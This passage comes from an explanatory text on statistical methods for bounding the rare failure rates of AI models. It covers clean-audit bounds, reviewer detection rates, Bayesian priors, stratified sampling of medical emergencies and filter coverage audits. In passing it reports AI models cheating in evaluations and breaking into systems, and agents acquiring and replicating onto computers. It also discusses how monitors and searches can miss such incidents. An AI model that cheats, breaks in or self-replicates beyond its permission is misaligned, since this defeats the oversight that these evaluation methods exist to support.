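According to Ladkin, the arithmetic holds only if reviewers detect every failure, including any that another failure hides. Reviewers who notice half of all dangerous doses can certify a limit of 2% from 300 clean answers, and those who notice a tenth can certify only 10%. Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers if reviewers notice every dangerous dose, 60,000 if they notice half, and 300,000 if they notice a tenth.

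Examiners can estimate *s* by planting known failures in the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose the reviewers catch all 20 planted failures and find no others in 300 real answers. With 97.5% confidence, they catch at least 83% of such failures. With the same confidence, they would record failures in fewer than 1.22% of real answers. Dividing 1.22% by 83% gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence overall because the two 2.5% chances of error add up. The calculation holds only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, since obvious errors would make *s* look too high.

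AISI did a similar check on an automatic monitor for cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. The monitor could still miss other cases, so AISI presents its counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

A search can also miss failures because it never reaches the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its scan of 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins, had relied on an AI agent's search that overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set, which contained a fourth break-in, in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

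The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. Finally, the search misses any incident that either stage misses, so if each stage caught 90% of the incidents that reached it, the whole search would catch 81%.

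Kaur proposes a comparable check on an entire testing procedure, by running it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Without knowing how often the procedure detects the capability in that model, nobody can judge how much it means when the procedure finds nothing in the model under test. Kaur adds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result.

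### From single attempts to whole tasks

The bound applies to the failure rate per trial, but the risk that matters may build up over many connected trials. Ladkin discusses a customer who wants to use an operating system for a safety function that may fail at most once in 10 million hours. The customer has records of about 100 million hours without a failure, roughly three times what the rule of three requires. But those hours are not independent trials, because an operating system's chance of failing depends on what has already happened. It is very unlikely to fail in the instant after it starts, and certain to fail in the last microseconds before an inevitable crash. Ladkin suggests treating each run from start-up to shut-down as one trial, which leaves far fewer trials. For an AI agent that keeps notes or a long conversation in memory, the equivalent trial is the whole session.

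Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out the consequences for agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps, such as acquiring computers and setting themselves up on them. Here the unwanted event is the agent's success. Because complete successes are rare, examiners often start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step and let it try that step a few times. An audit is clean if the agent never completes a step. In actual use, however, the agent may make many attempts, and how far the clean result still applies depends on what the agent loses after a failed attempt.

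Their example has four steps, with ten failed tries at each. The examiners want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. An agent that succeeded 8.8% of the time at every step would fail all 40 tries 2.5% of the time, so 8.8% is the highest success rate, if it is the same at every step, that the audit cannot rule out at that confidence. An agent equally good at all four steps is the worst case for both calculations below.

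If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to succeed four times in a row. Any four consecutive attempts all succeed with probability 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 16,600. A sequence of *B* attempts has *B* − 3 places where such a run could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

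If the agent keeps every step it has completed, it needs only four successes, however many unsuccessful attempts come between them. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same 40 tries support a budget of only 10 attempts.

| | Progress lost after each unsuccessful attempt | Progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| Successes needed | Four in a row | Four in total |
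| Attempts covered by the clean audit | 169 | 10 |
| Clean tries needed to cover a million attempts, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

The last row shows how much the difference grows with longer use. The number of clean tries needed for a four-step task grows only with the fourth root of the number of attempts when progress is lost, but in direct proportion to it when progress is kept. An agent that saves its files after each step, or has a user who restarts it from the last working version, is much closer to keeping its progress than to losing it.

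The numbers come from an audit that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten unguided tries at each step of a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete run, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

Both budgets depend on the transport assumption. For an agent in use, this requires that the chance of completing a step never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. An agent would violate the assumption if it learned from its earlier attempts or reached a step in a better position than the examiners prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

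A shared cause can violate the assumption even if the average success rate at each step is exactly right. Suppose a task has two steps, and a leaked password works in 1% of campaigns. When the password works, an agent can do both steps; otherwise it can do neither. Examiners who test each step in fresh campaigns measure a success rate of 1% for each. Multiplying the rates suggests that an agent with two attempts completes the task once in 10,000 campaigns, but it actually does so once in 100.

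## Whether prior evidence can replace samples

The rule of three uses only the answers in the audit. Developers usually know more, including how earlier versions behaved and how they trained the new one. Bayesian inference lets examiners count this knowledge as evidence. Before the audit, they write down how probable they consider each possible failure rate, which is called the prior. They then update it with the audit's result to get the posterior. With a strong enough prior, 300 clean answers can support a limit far below 1 in 100. But most of the support then comes from the prior, which the examiners have to justify.

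### Combining a belief with a clean audit

After *n* clean answers, each candidate failure rate keeps its prior weight multiplied by the chance that a model with that rate would pass:

posterior(*p*) ∝ prior(*p*) × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

After 300 clean answers, a failure rate of 1 in 100 keeps 5% of its weight, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 keeps 97%. The examiners then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

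Analysts often choose a beta distribution for the prior because it makes the update simple. If none of *n* sampled answers fails, a beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* becomes a beta posterior with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*. Winkler and colleagues explain that such a prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. The chance that the next answer fails is then *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Unlike a confidence bound, the posterior's 95% limit is a failure rate that this particular model has a 95% probability of not exceeding.

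Examiners who want to stay neutral often use a prior meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior, with *a* and *b* both 1, treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with both at 0.5, puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent results whether they work with the failure rate or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm.

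| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | 95% limit after 300 clean answers | Chance that the next answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 failure in 2 trials | 0.99% | 1 in 302 |
| Jeffreys | half a failure in 1 trial | 0.64% | 1 in 602 |

At a million uses a day, the developer would expect about 3,300 failures a day under the uniform prior and about 1,700 under the Jeffreys prior. If the audit had found 30 failures, the two estimated failure rates would have been almost the same, at 10.3% and 10.1%. When an audit finds no failures, a larger sample lowers both estimates, but the first stays about twice the second. This is because each estimate is roughly *a*/*n*, where *n* is the sample size and *a* is set by the prior.

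Winkler and colleagues found that the disagreement can be much worse. If *a* and *b* are equal, shrinking them towards zero can bring the 95% limit after a clean sample as close to zero as the analyst likes. They conclude that these priors are not really uninformative when a sample contains no failures. Each prior also gives a 50% chance that the failure rate is above one half, which no developer believes about a model that is nearly ready for release.

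They therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. For the new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. The posterior limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

The prior in that example also makes an assumption that is easy to miss. The beta distribution that fits those two judgements has *a* = 0.042, and it implies, before any patient receives the new agent, about a two-in-three chance that the risk is below 1 in a million. A radiologist who agreed with both judgements might well reject that implication. Examiners who use an informative prior should check what it implies about very low failure rates, because a clean audit cannot correct the prior there.

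Winkler and colleagues have a better argument against always using the upper limit. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at under 2%, while using the posterior mean put it at about 5%. The upper limit was a cautious estimate of the test's error rate, but it made the child's risk look falsely low. Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to be candid instead and report the whole posterior.

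### How far 300 clean answers move a belief

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model fails once in 10,000 uses and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. The first model would pass a 300-answer audit 97% of the time and the second 74%. After a clean audit, the developer should be

(0.9 × 0.970) / (0.9 × 0.970 + 0.1 × 0.741) = 92%

sure of the lower rate. If the audit had found one failure, this would have dropped to 54%.

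| Belief in the lower rate before the audit | After 300 clean answers | After 3,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 62% |
| 50% | 57% | 94% |
| 90% | 92% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Two people who disagree about the model before a 300-answer audit will still disagree after it. After 3,000 clean answers they will be much closer, but only because the higher of the two possible failure rates is 1 in 1,000. If the rates were instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, 3,000 clean answers would raise a 90% belief in the lower rate only to 91%.

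The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move anyone's belief, whatever they thought before. It is the probability of the result if the model is bad divided by the probability of the same result if the model is good. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is bad by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts with no failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.77 when a bad model fails at a rate of 0.001 and a good one at 0.0005. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is bad at 43%. If one of the 520 prompts had failed, the ratio would be 1.54 and the chance would be 61%.

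A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a model fails either 1 in 100 uses or 1 in 200, then by Kaur's formula 520 clean prompts shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. Even one failure in 520 prompts would favour the lower rate, because the higher one would produce five on average. In a test of this size, where the lower rate is half the higher one, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only if the higher rate is more than about 1 in 750.

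Kaur extends the calculation to red-teaming campaigns, in which experts actively try to make a model misbehave. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. An ordinary test of the 0.001 rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift them as far. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of good models, the factor would be only 1.5. A campaign that usually succeeds against bad models is therefore informative only if it usually fails against good ones.

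The prior also determines how many answers a decision requires. Kaur's regulator, who started from even odds, needed 92,097 clean answers to tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate. By the same formula, a regulator with the same priorities who starts out 90% sure that the model is safe needs about 48,200. One who is 99% sure needs 201, and one who is slightly more certain than that needs none. Prior evidence can therefore replace samples completely, but then the audit contributes nothing to the decision.

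### Extreme claims need extreme priors

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what engineers can conclude from a long period without a failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate per hour, and described beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, the counterpart of the beta for rates over time. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

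((*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

where *a* and *b* describe the prior. To represent ignorance, they would have liked to make both almost zero, but with no failures the calculation then stops giving a valid probability. They chose a flat prior instead, which gives equal weight to every failure rate from zero to infinity. The formula becomes *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

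If an audit starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate, 300 clean answers give a 50% chance that the next 300 will also be clean, and a 0.03% chance that the next million will be. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance for the next 300 to 71%, but still gives less than a 2% chance of a million clean answers.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their flat prior is unrealistic, so they also calculated how strong a prior would have to be for a short test to be enough. Suppose engineers need a 50% chance that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. Before the test, one prior that is just strong enough already gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gives it 49.9%. With either prior, the engineers need nearly all of the required confidence before they run the test.

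This is the Bayesian counterpart of Butler and Finelli's argument that nobody can test for such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether anything could justify such a strong prior. One candidate is a good development process. If a method has produced an adequate system in all *n* past projects and the engineers began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Formal proof is another candidate, but a proof may contain an error or apply to a description that doesn't match the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini think it doesn't help enough to close a gap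 of several orders of magnitude.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after about twenty years and judged that its basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the tests were realistic and the automatic checks on the results were correct. Language-model developers face the same problem when a grader replaces human readers. Littlewood and Strigini also said that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability can be supported, although the paper was commonly read as ruling out anything below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The achievable figure depends on the system and the evidence. If they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident engineers are in a claim and on the chance that a program has no faults at all.

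### Reasoning from the worst prior

Few experts can state a probability for every possible failure rate, but many can state one or two beliefs about that rate. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic result from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

The idea grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the assessors reviewed the rest of the plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Some of them seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out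 when such reasoning is justified.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, and specifies nothing else about it. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts probability 1 − *x* on a failure rate of exactly *y* and the remaining *x* on a system that always fails. The chance that the next use fails is then *x* + *y* − *xy*. An expert whose bound is 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in it to claim that this chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

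Clean results help a lot because they rule out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has only two points, *y* and a higher rate *z*. The rate *z* has to be low enough for the system to pass the test and high enough to do damage. The table applies their formula to the 300-answer audit.

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case chance that the next answer fails, before the audit | After 300 clean answers |
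|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 970 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 8,900 |

These figures are correctly calculated and far better than the uniform prior's 1 in 302, but the last row starts from 99% confidence in the limit that the developer wants to certify. An audit would need 46,050 clean answers to support that limit at 99% confidence, so the developer needs other evidence of similar strength to justify the prior.

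The method also cannot give a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000, however many clean answers there are, because the worst prior puts no weight below *y*. A clean audit cannot increase the guaranteed confidence in that limit either, because the worst prior for that question places the doubtful 1% just above 1 in 10,000, where a clean sample cannot separate it from the rest. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one question need not be conservative for another.

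An expert who thinks a program might be perfect can justify a lower estimate of its failure rate than the trials alone would support. Suppose the expert gives the program a 10% chance of having no faults and otherwise assumes that it fails once in 10,000 uses. The chance that it is perfect rises to only 10.3% after 300 clean trials, but reaches 69% after 30,000 and approaches 100% as clean trials continue. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a particular operating environment, and considers it possible for sufficiently simple software.

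A prior belief that a language model will never give a dangerous dose is hard to justify. The model chooses its words by chance, so such an answer may be very unlikely but still possible. The belief would be more reasonable for a short program that blocks every dose above a fixed limit. Zhao also studies "quasi-perfection", which allows a tiny failure rate, but this still requires justifying a prior probability that the rate is that low.

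Other work relaxes the assumption that trials are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let assessors include their doubts about independence in the prior and still derive a limit from tests without failures. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) search a collection of Bayesian problems for the worst prediction.

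*HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to language models. It replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of results. It also weights each kind of task by its share of real use, and estimates the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. An illustrative coin-flip example in the paper lets *a* and *b* each vary from 1 to 3. With that set of priors, 300 clean answers would put the chance that the next one fails anywhere from 0.33% to 0.99%. The range shows how much the result depends on the prior.

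HIP-LLM also pools evidence across related tasks, so good results in one programming language raise the estimate for another. This is sensible if a model tends to do well or badly on both. But it could hide damage to the model's answers on a rare kind of input. If a round of self-training had spoiled only the answers about overdoses, hundreds of good answers to routine medical questions would make the overdose answers look safer than they were.

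### Operating history as evidence

A record of failure-free use is the most obvious source of a strong prior. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum failure probability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how much failure-free use each limit requires at 95% confidence.

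| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands | Limit per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The 300-answer audit matches level 2, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 matches level 4, the strictest, if we compare only sample sizes. The comparison is loose because, as Ladkin notes, the standard sets these limits for complete safety functions, including hardware, and gives none for software alone. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the requirement still applies to the software, but they know of very few cases in which developers have shown that their software meets such a requirement.

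These figures depend on the same conditions as the bound from a clean audit: inputs that match future use, a constant chance of failure and complete detection of failures. Ladkin and Littlewood also require each trial to start from a known state, unaffected by the one before. Some programs that use memory can meet this requirement. For example, a controller that tracks temperature over several minutes meets it if engineers treat the whole sequence of readings as one input and the program then resets. But restarting a program does not always clear its state. Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to help generate random numbers, so traces of the previous run remain.

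A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh can meet the last condition, but one that remembers users across conversations can meet it only if each user's whole history is treated as one trial. The other conditions are harder to meet because users bring new questions every month, and a developer must estimate how many failures the record missed before using it as a prior.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues for measuring anyway. A safety engineer who cannot measure a program's reliability may assume that it almost never fails, and then spend money on the wrong part of the system. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the part fails with probability 1 in 100. A separate component fails with probability 1 in 100,000. If the program almost never fails, the separate component is the main risk.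 But if the engineer can justify a failure probability of only 1 in 100 for the program, then the program and its backup fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, assuming they fail independently. That is ten times the risk from the separate component. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to set the priorities.

Ashmore also shows that the testing is sometimes feasible. Supporting a failure rate limit of 1 in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests, which is easy for small programs. For a control program with three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches as inputs, a modest 32-core computer could test all 134 million combinations within a day, making statistics unnecessary. Checking the results took nearly all the time, since each core ran 320 tests a second with checking but could run about a million without it. Nobody can test a language model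 on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of just ten pieces.

### When an earlier version can support a new one

Developers who retrain a model often have much more evidence about the old version than the new one. Regulators already accept some safety arguments based on comparison with an existing system. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before.

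*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this argument. An assessor states a belief about the old system's failure rate and a probability that the new system is no worse. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the previous model failed at most once in 10,000 uses, and 90% sure that retraining did not raise its failure rate. Before any audit of the new model, the worst-case chance that its next answer fails is 11%. After 300 clean answers, the paper's formula puts that chance at about 1 in 4,100. The old evidence helps, since the uniform prior gives 1 in 302, but the result cannot fall below 1 in 10,000 unless the developer has stronger beliefs about the old model.

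Littlewood and colleagues proved that using the old model's posterior as the new model's prior is optimistic, even when the developer is certain that the new model is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, while the true worst case is 1 in 38,000. The method ignores the possibility that a bad old system may have improved just enough to pass the tests, so it gives too much weight to the chance that the system was excellent all along.

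The value of prior evidence then depends on the probability that retraining did no harm. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which assessors had put a number on their belief that a change was harmless. They expect that belief to be strongest when engineers add a safety check around an unchanged system. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A self-training loop tends to damage rare cases first, so a steady average score is weak evidence that retraining did no harm.

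A developer could try to base the probability on past rounds. If the rounds are alike and the developer starts from no opinion, eight past rounds, all harmless, would give a 90% chance that the next is harmless too, and 98 would give 99%. But to establish that even one of those rounds had left the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have needed about 30,000 clean answers from that round's model.

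## Auditing the dangerous inputs separately

A random audit of 300 answers usually contains no medical emergencies when they make up 0.1% of use. Examiners can instead collect emergencies on purpose and audit them as a separate group, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

### How a stratified audit works

The examiners first write a definition of an emergency that is precise enough for two reviewers to usually agree on whether a message qualifies. They then run a filter over the model's real traffic to find these messages, using a list of keywords, a small classifier or another language model. Reviewers draw a random sample from the emergencies it finds, judge the model's answers, and calculate a bound on the failure rate within the stratum.

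If a round of self-training has left the model failing on half of all emergencies, an audit of five emergencies has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>) of finding at least one failure. A random audit would need thousands of answers to have the same chance.

If the reviewers read 300 answers to emergencies and find no failures, the failure rate on emergencies is below 1% with 95% confidence. Since emergencies make up 0.1% of uses, they then add at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. At a million uses a day, that is at most 10 failures.

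To bound the overall rate, the examiners multiply each stratum's bound, *u*<sub>s</sub>, by its share of use and add the results:

*p* ≤ *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so with two strata the examiners should use 97.5% bounds. The emergencies, with no failures in 300 answers, then contribute up to 1.2 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. An overall limit of 1 in 10,000 leaves 8.8 in 100,000 for all other questions, which requires about 42,000 answers to those questions without a failure.

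Adding the bounds is more cautious than necessary because it assumes that the model is at its worst in both strata at once. Examiners who only want to certify the overall limit can consider the model most likely to pass despite a failure rate above that limit. With 300 emergencies in the audit, that model fails only outside emergencies, and examiners need about 29,926 clean answers to other questions to hold its chance of passing to 5%. A plain random audit needs 29,956 clean answers in total. Examiners therefore still need almost as many answers from the other 99.9% of use as a plain audit needs overall, but by reading 270 more answers in total, they also get a useful limit on failures in emergencies.

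The calculation also depends on estimates of the shares of use. If emergencies were actually 0.5% of use, they could add as much as 1 in 20,000 to the overall failure rate, even with the same 300 clean answers.

A model can fail on about half the inputs in a high-stakes stratum. In early 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

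Examiners who write their own emergency cases don't need a filter, but the result may then depend on how they write the cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on both the study's rigid format and messages written the way patients write. It concluded that the format itself affects how a model behaves, and that researchers need to measure this effect. A bound from written cases therefore applies to real emergencies only if the model behaves the same way on both.

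### What the filter misses

Suppose the filter catches four emergencies in five and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Out of a million messages, 1,000 of them emergencies, it flags 800 emergencies and 9,990 others, so reviewers must read about 4,000 flagged messages to find 300 emergencies. OpenAI faces the same tradeoff when it looks for conversations about mental health crises, and it accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

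False alarms only waste time. The 200 emergencies that the filter misses, 0.02% of use, are a more serious problem. The model could fail on every one of them without the audit showing it. That would be an overall failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. Among emergencies, the failure rate could be as high as 21%, even though the reviewers bounded it at 1% for the ones the filter caught.

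The emergencies the filter misses may also be the ones the model handles worst. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A filter can easily find someone who asks what to do about an overdose, but not someone who mentions new tablets in one message and feeling drowsy ten messages later. The model may overlook the danger in the second case for the same reason.

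Asking the model how confident it is would not solve this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, a 2026 study, asked chatbots to rate their confidence as they judged how urgently each person needed help. In all 23 cases where a chatbot underrated an emergency, it reported high confidence, so a filter for low-confidence answers would have found none of them.

To learn how much the filter misses, reviewers have to sample the messages it did not flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading only flagged messages cannot put a useful limit on the number of misses. It also proves that the reading required grows in proportion to the number of unflagged messages divided by the number of misses reviewers want to rule out. This holds even if they choose each message based on earlier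 results or read the whole flagged set.

Checking the filter is therefore a rare-event problem too. If the filter misses a fifth of emergencies, about 1 in 5,000 unflagged messages is an emergency, and 94% of samples of 300 will contain none. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than a fifth of emergencies, an auditor would have to check about 15,000 unflagged messages and find no emergencies. To show that it misses no more than 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 and again find none.

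This reading is quick because the reviewer only has to decide whether a message describes an emergency and can ignore the model's answer. At ten seconds a message, 15,000 messages take about 42 hours.

A filter that misses emergencies in only a small share of messages can still miss a large share of the emergencies. After reviewing 3,000 unflagged messages and finding no emergency, the examiners can conclude that missed emergencies make up less than about 0.1% of use. But the emergencies the filter caught make up only 0.08% of use, so it could be missing more than half of all emergencies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning and add that examiners must finalize the filter before they look at the results. If the examiners adjust the filter to catch an emergency it missed, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version.

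Lawyers have the same difficulty when they use software to find relevant documents for a court case. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate that a random sample should contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of relevant documents the software has found. If 1% of documents are relevant, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 to get that many. If emergencies make up 0.1% of use, the same calculation gives a sample of about 385,000.

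Yang and colleagues also describe an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents left behind to within two percentage points, but that margin is 100 times the 0.02% at issue here. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of about this size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

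The check works much better when misses are common, because a modest sample can then find several. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 papers that screening still excluded. Seven belonged in the review. Weighted by reason for exclusion, the estimated share of wrong exclusions was 4.5% (95% interval 0.7% to 8.4%).

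### Dividing a fixed budget between strata

Suppose the reviewers can still read only 300 answers. The simplest rule divides these among the types of input in proportion to use, so emergencies get 0.3 of an answer, which rounds to zero.

Survey statisticians often use a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which Wright (2016) sets out in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary within it:

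*n*<sub>s</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>s</sub> √(*p*<sub>s</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>))

Neyman's rule gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. But emergencies hardly affect that rate, so the rule assigns few answers to them. If the model fails on 50% of emergencies and 2% of other questions, the rule assigns one answer out of 300 to emergencies.

To estimate expected harm precisely, examiners should also multiply each stratum's term by its severity weight, *h*<sub>s</sub>. The table compares the rules for weights of 100 and 10,000, where an ordinary mistake has a weight of 1.

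| Rule | Emergencies | Other questions | Chance of seeing a failure on an emergency | 95% bound for emergencies if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0 | 300 | 0% | none |
| Variance (Neyman) | 1 | 299 | 50% | 95% |
| Severity weight of 100 | 79 | 221 | over 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Severity weight of 10,000 | 292 | 8 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

The largest weight leaves only eight other questions, and even if the model answers all of them cleanly, the upper bound on its failure rate for those questions is 31%. A weight of 100 is enough to expose the damage and still leaves most of the budget for ordinary use.

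Neyman's rule also requires failure rates that the examiners don't yet know. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro therefore consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models and divide the sample by share instead (*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, 2026). A small trial audit may not help, because if it finds no failures in a stratum, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns that stratum none of the sample.

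The severity rule depends less on guessing the failure rate well. If the examiners assumed that the model still failed on only 1% of emergencies, as it did before the damage, a weight of 100 would assign 20 answers to emergencies. If the true failure rate were 50%, those 20 answers would almost certainly include failures.

Another option is to adjust the allocation as results arrive. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that favours both strata with many observed failures and strata whose failure rate is still uncertain. A few clean answers therefore do not remove a stratum from the audit.

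Fine-tuning the split by variance usually gains little. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada paper, proves that precision barely changes near the best compromise between Neyman's rule and division by share. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* found that varying the share of human review between two strata saved at most 12.9% of the reviews, even when an automatic judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other.

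When readings cost more in some strata than in others, one of Wright's methods divides each stratum's weight by the square root of the cost of one reading. If a doctor's check of an emergency costs 25 times as much as an ordinary reading, the weight given to emergencies falls to a fifth. Wright also allows a minimum sample in every stratum, which is a sensible precaution for dangerous ones.

For certification, it is simpler to set a limit on the failure rate in each stratum and calculate the sample size from it. At 95% confidence, a limit of 1% requires 299 clean answers in each dangerous stratum, however rare the stratum is. The total rises with the number of strata, and rises faster if all the limits must hold together. With ten dangerous strata and 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, each stratum needs 528 clean answers, for a total of 5,280.

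### Searching for failures on purpose

Red-teamers go further than a stratified audit by choosing the inputs they think are most likely to make the model fail. This is often the fastest way to prove that a model can fail. Kaur points out that a reproducible failure can be very strong evidence. If a procedure would give a false positive for only 1% of models incapable of some dangerous behaviour, a reproduced positive result multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by about 100.

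But we can't estimate from the red-teamers' successes how often users will encounter the failure, because the red-teamers did not draw their inputs at random from real use. For the same reason, an unsuccessful search gives no bound on the failure rate. If an expert designs 300 prompts to break the model and none succeeds, the rule of three does not apply. The model may be safe, or the expert may have missed the inputs that make it fail.

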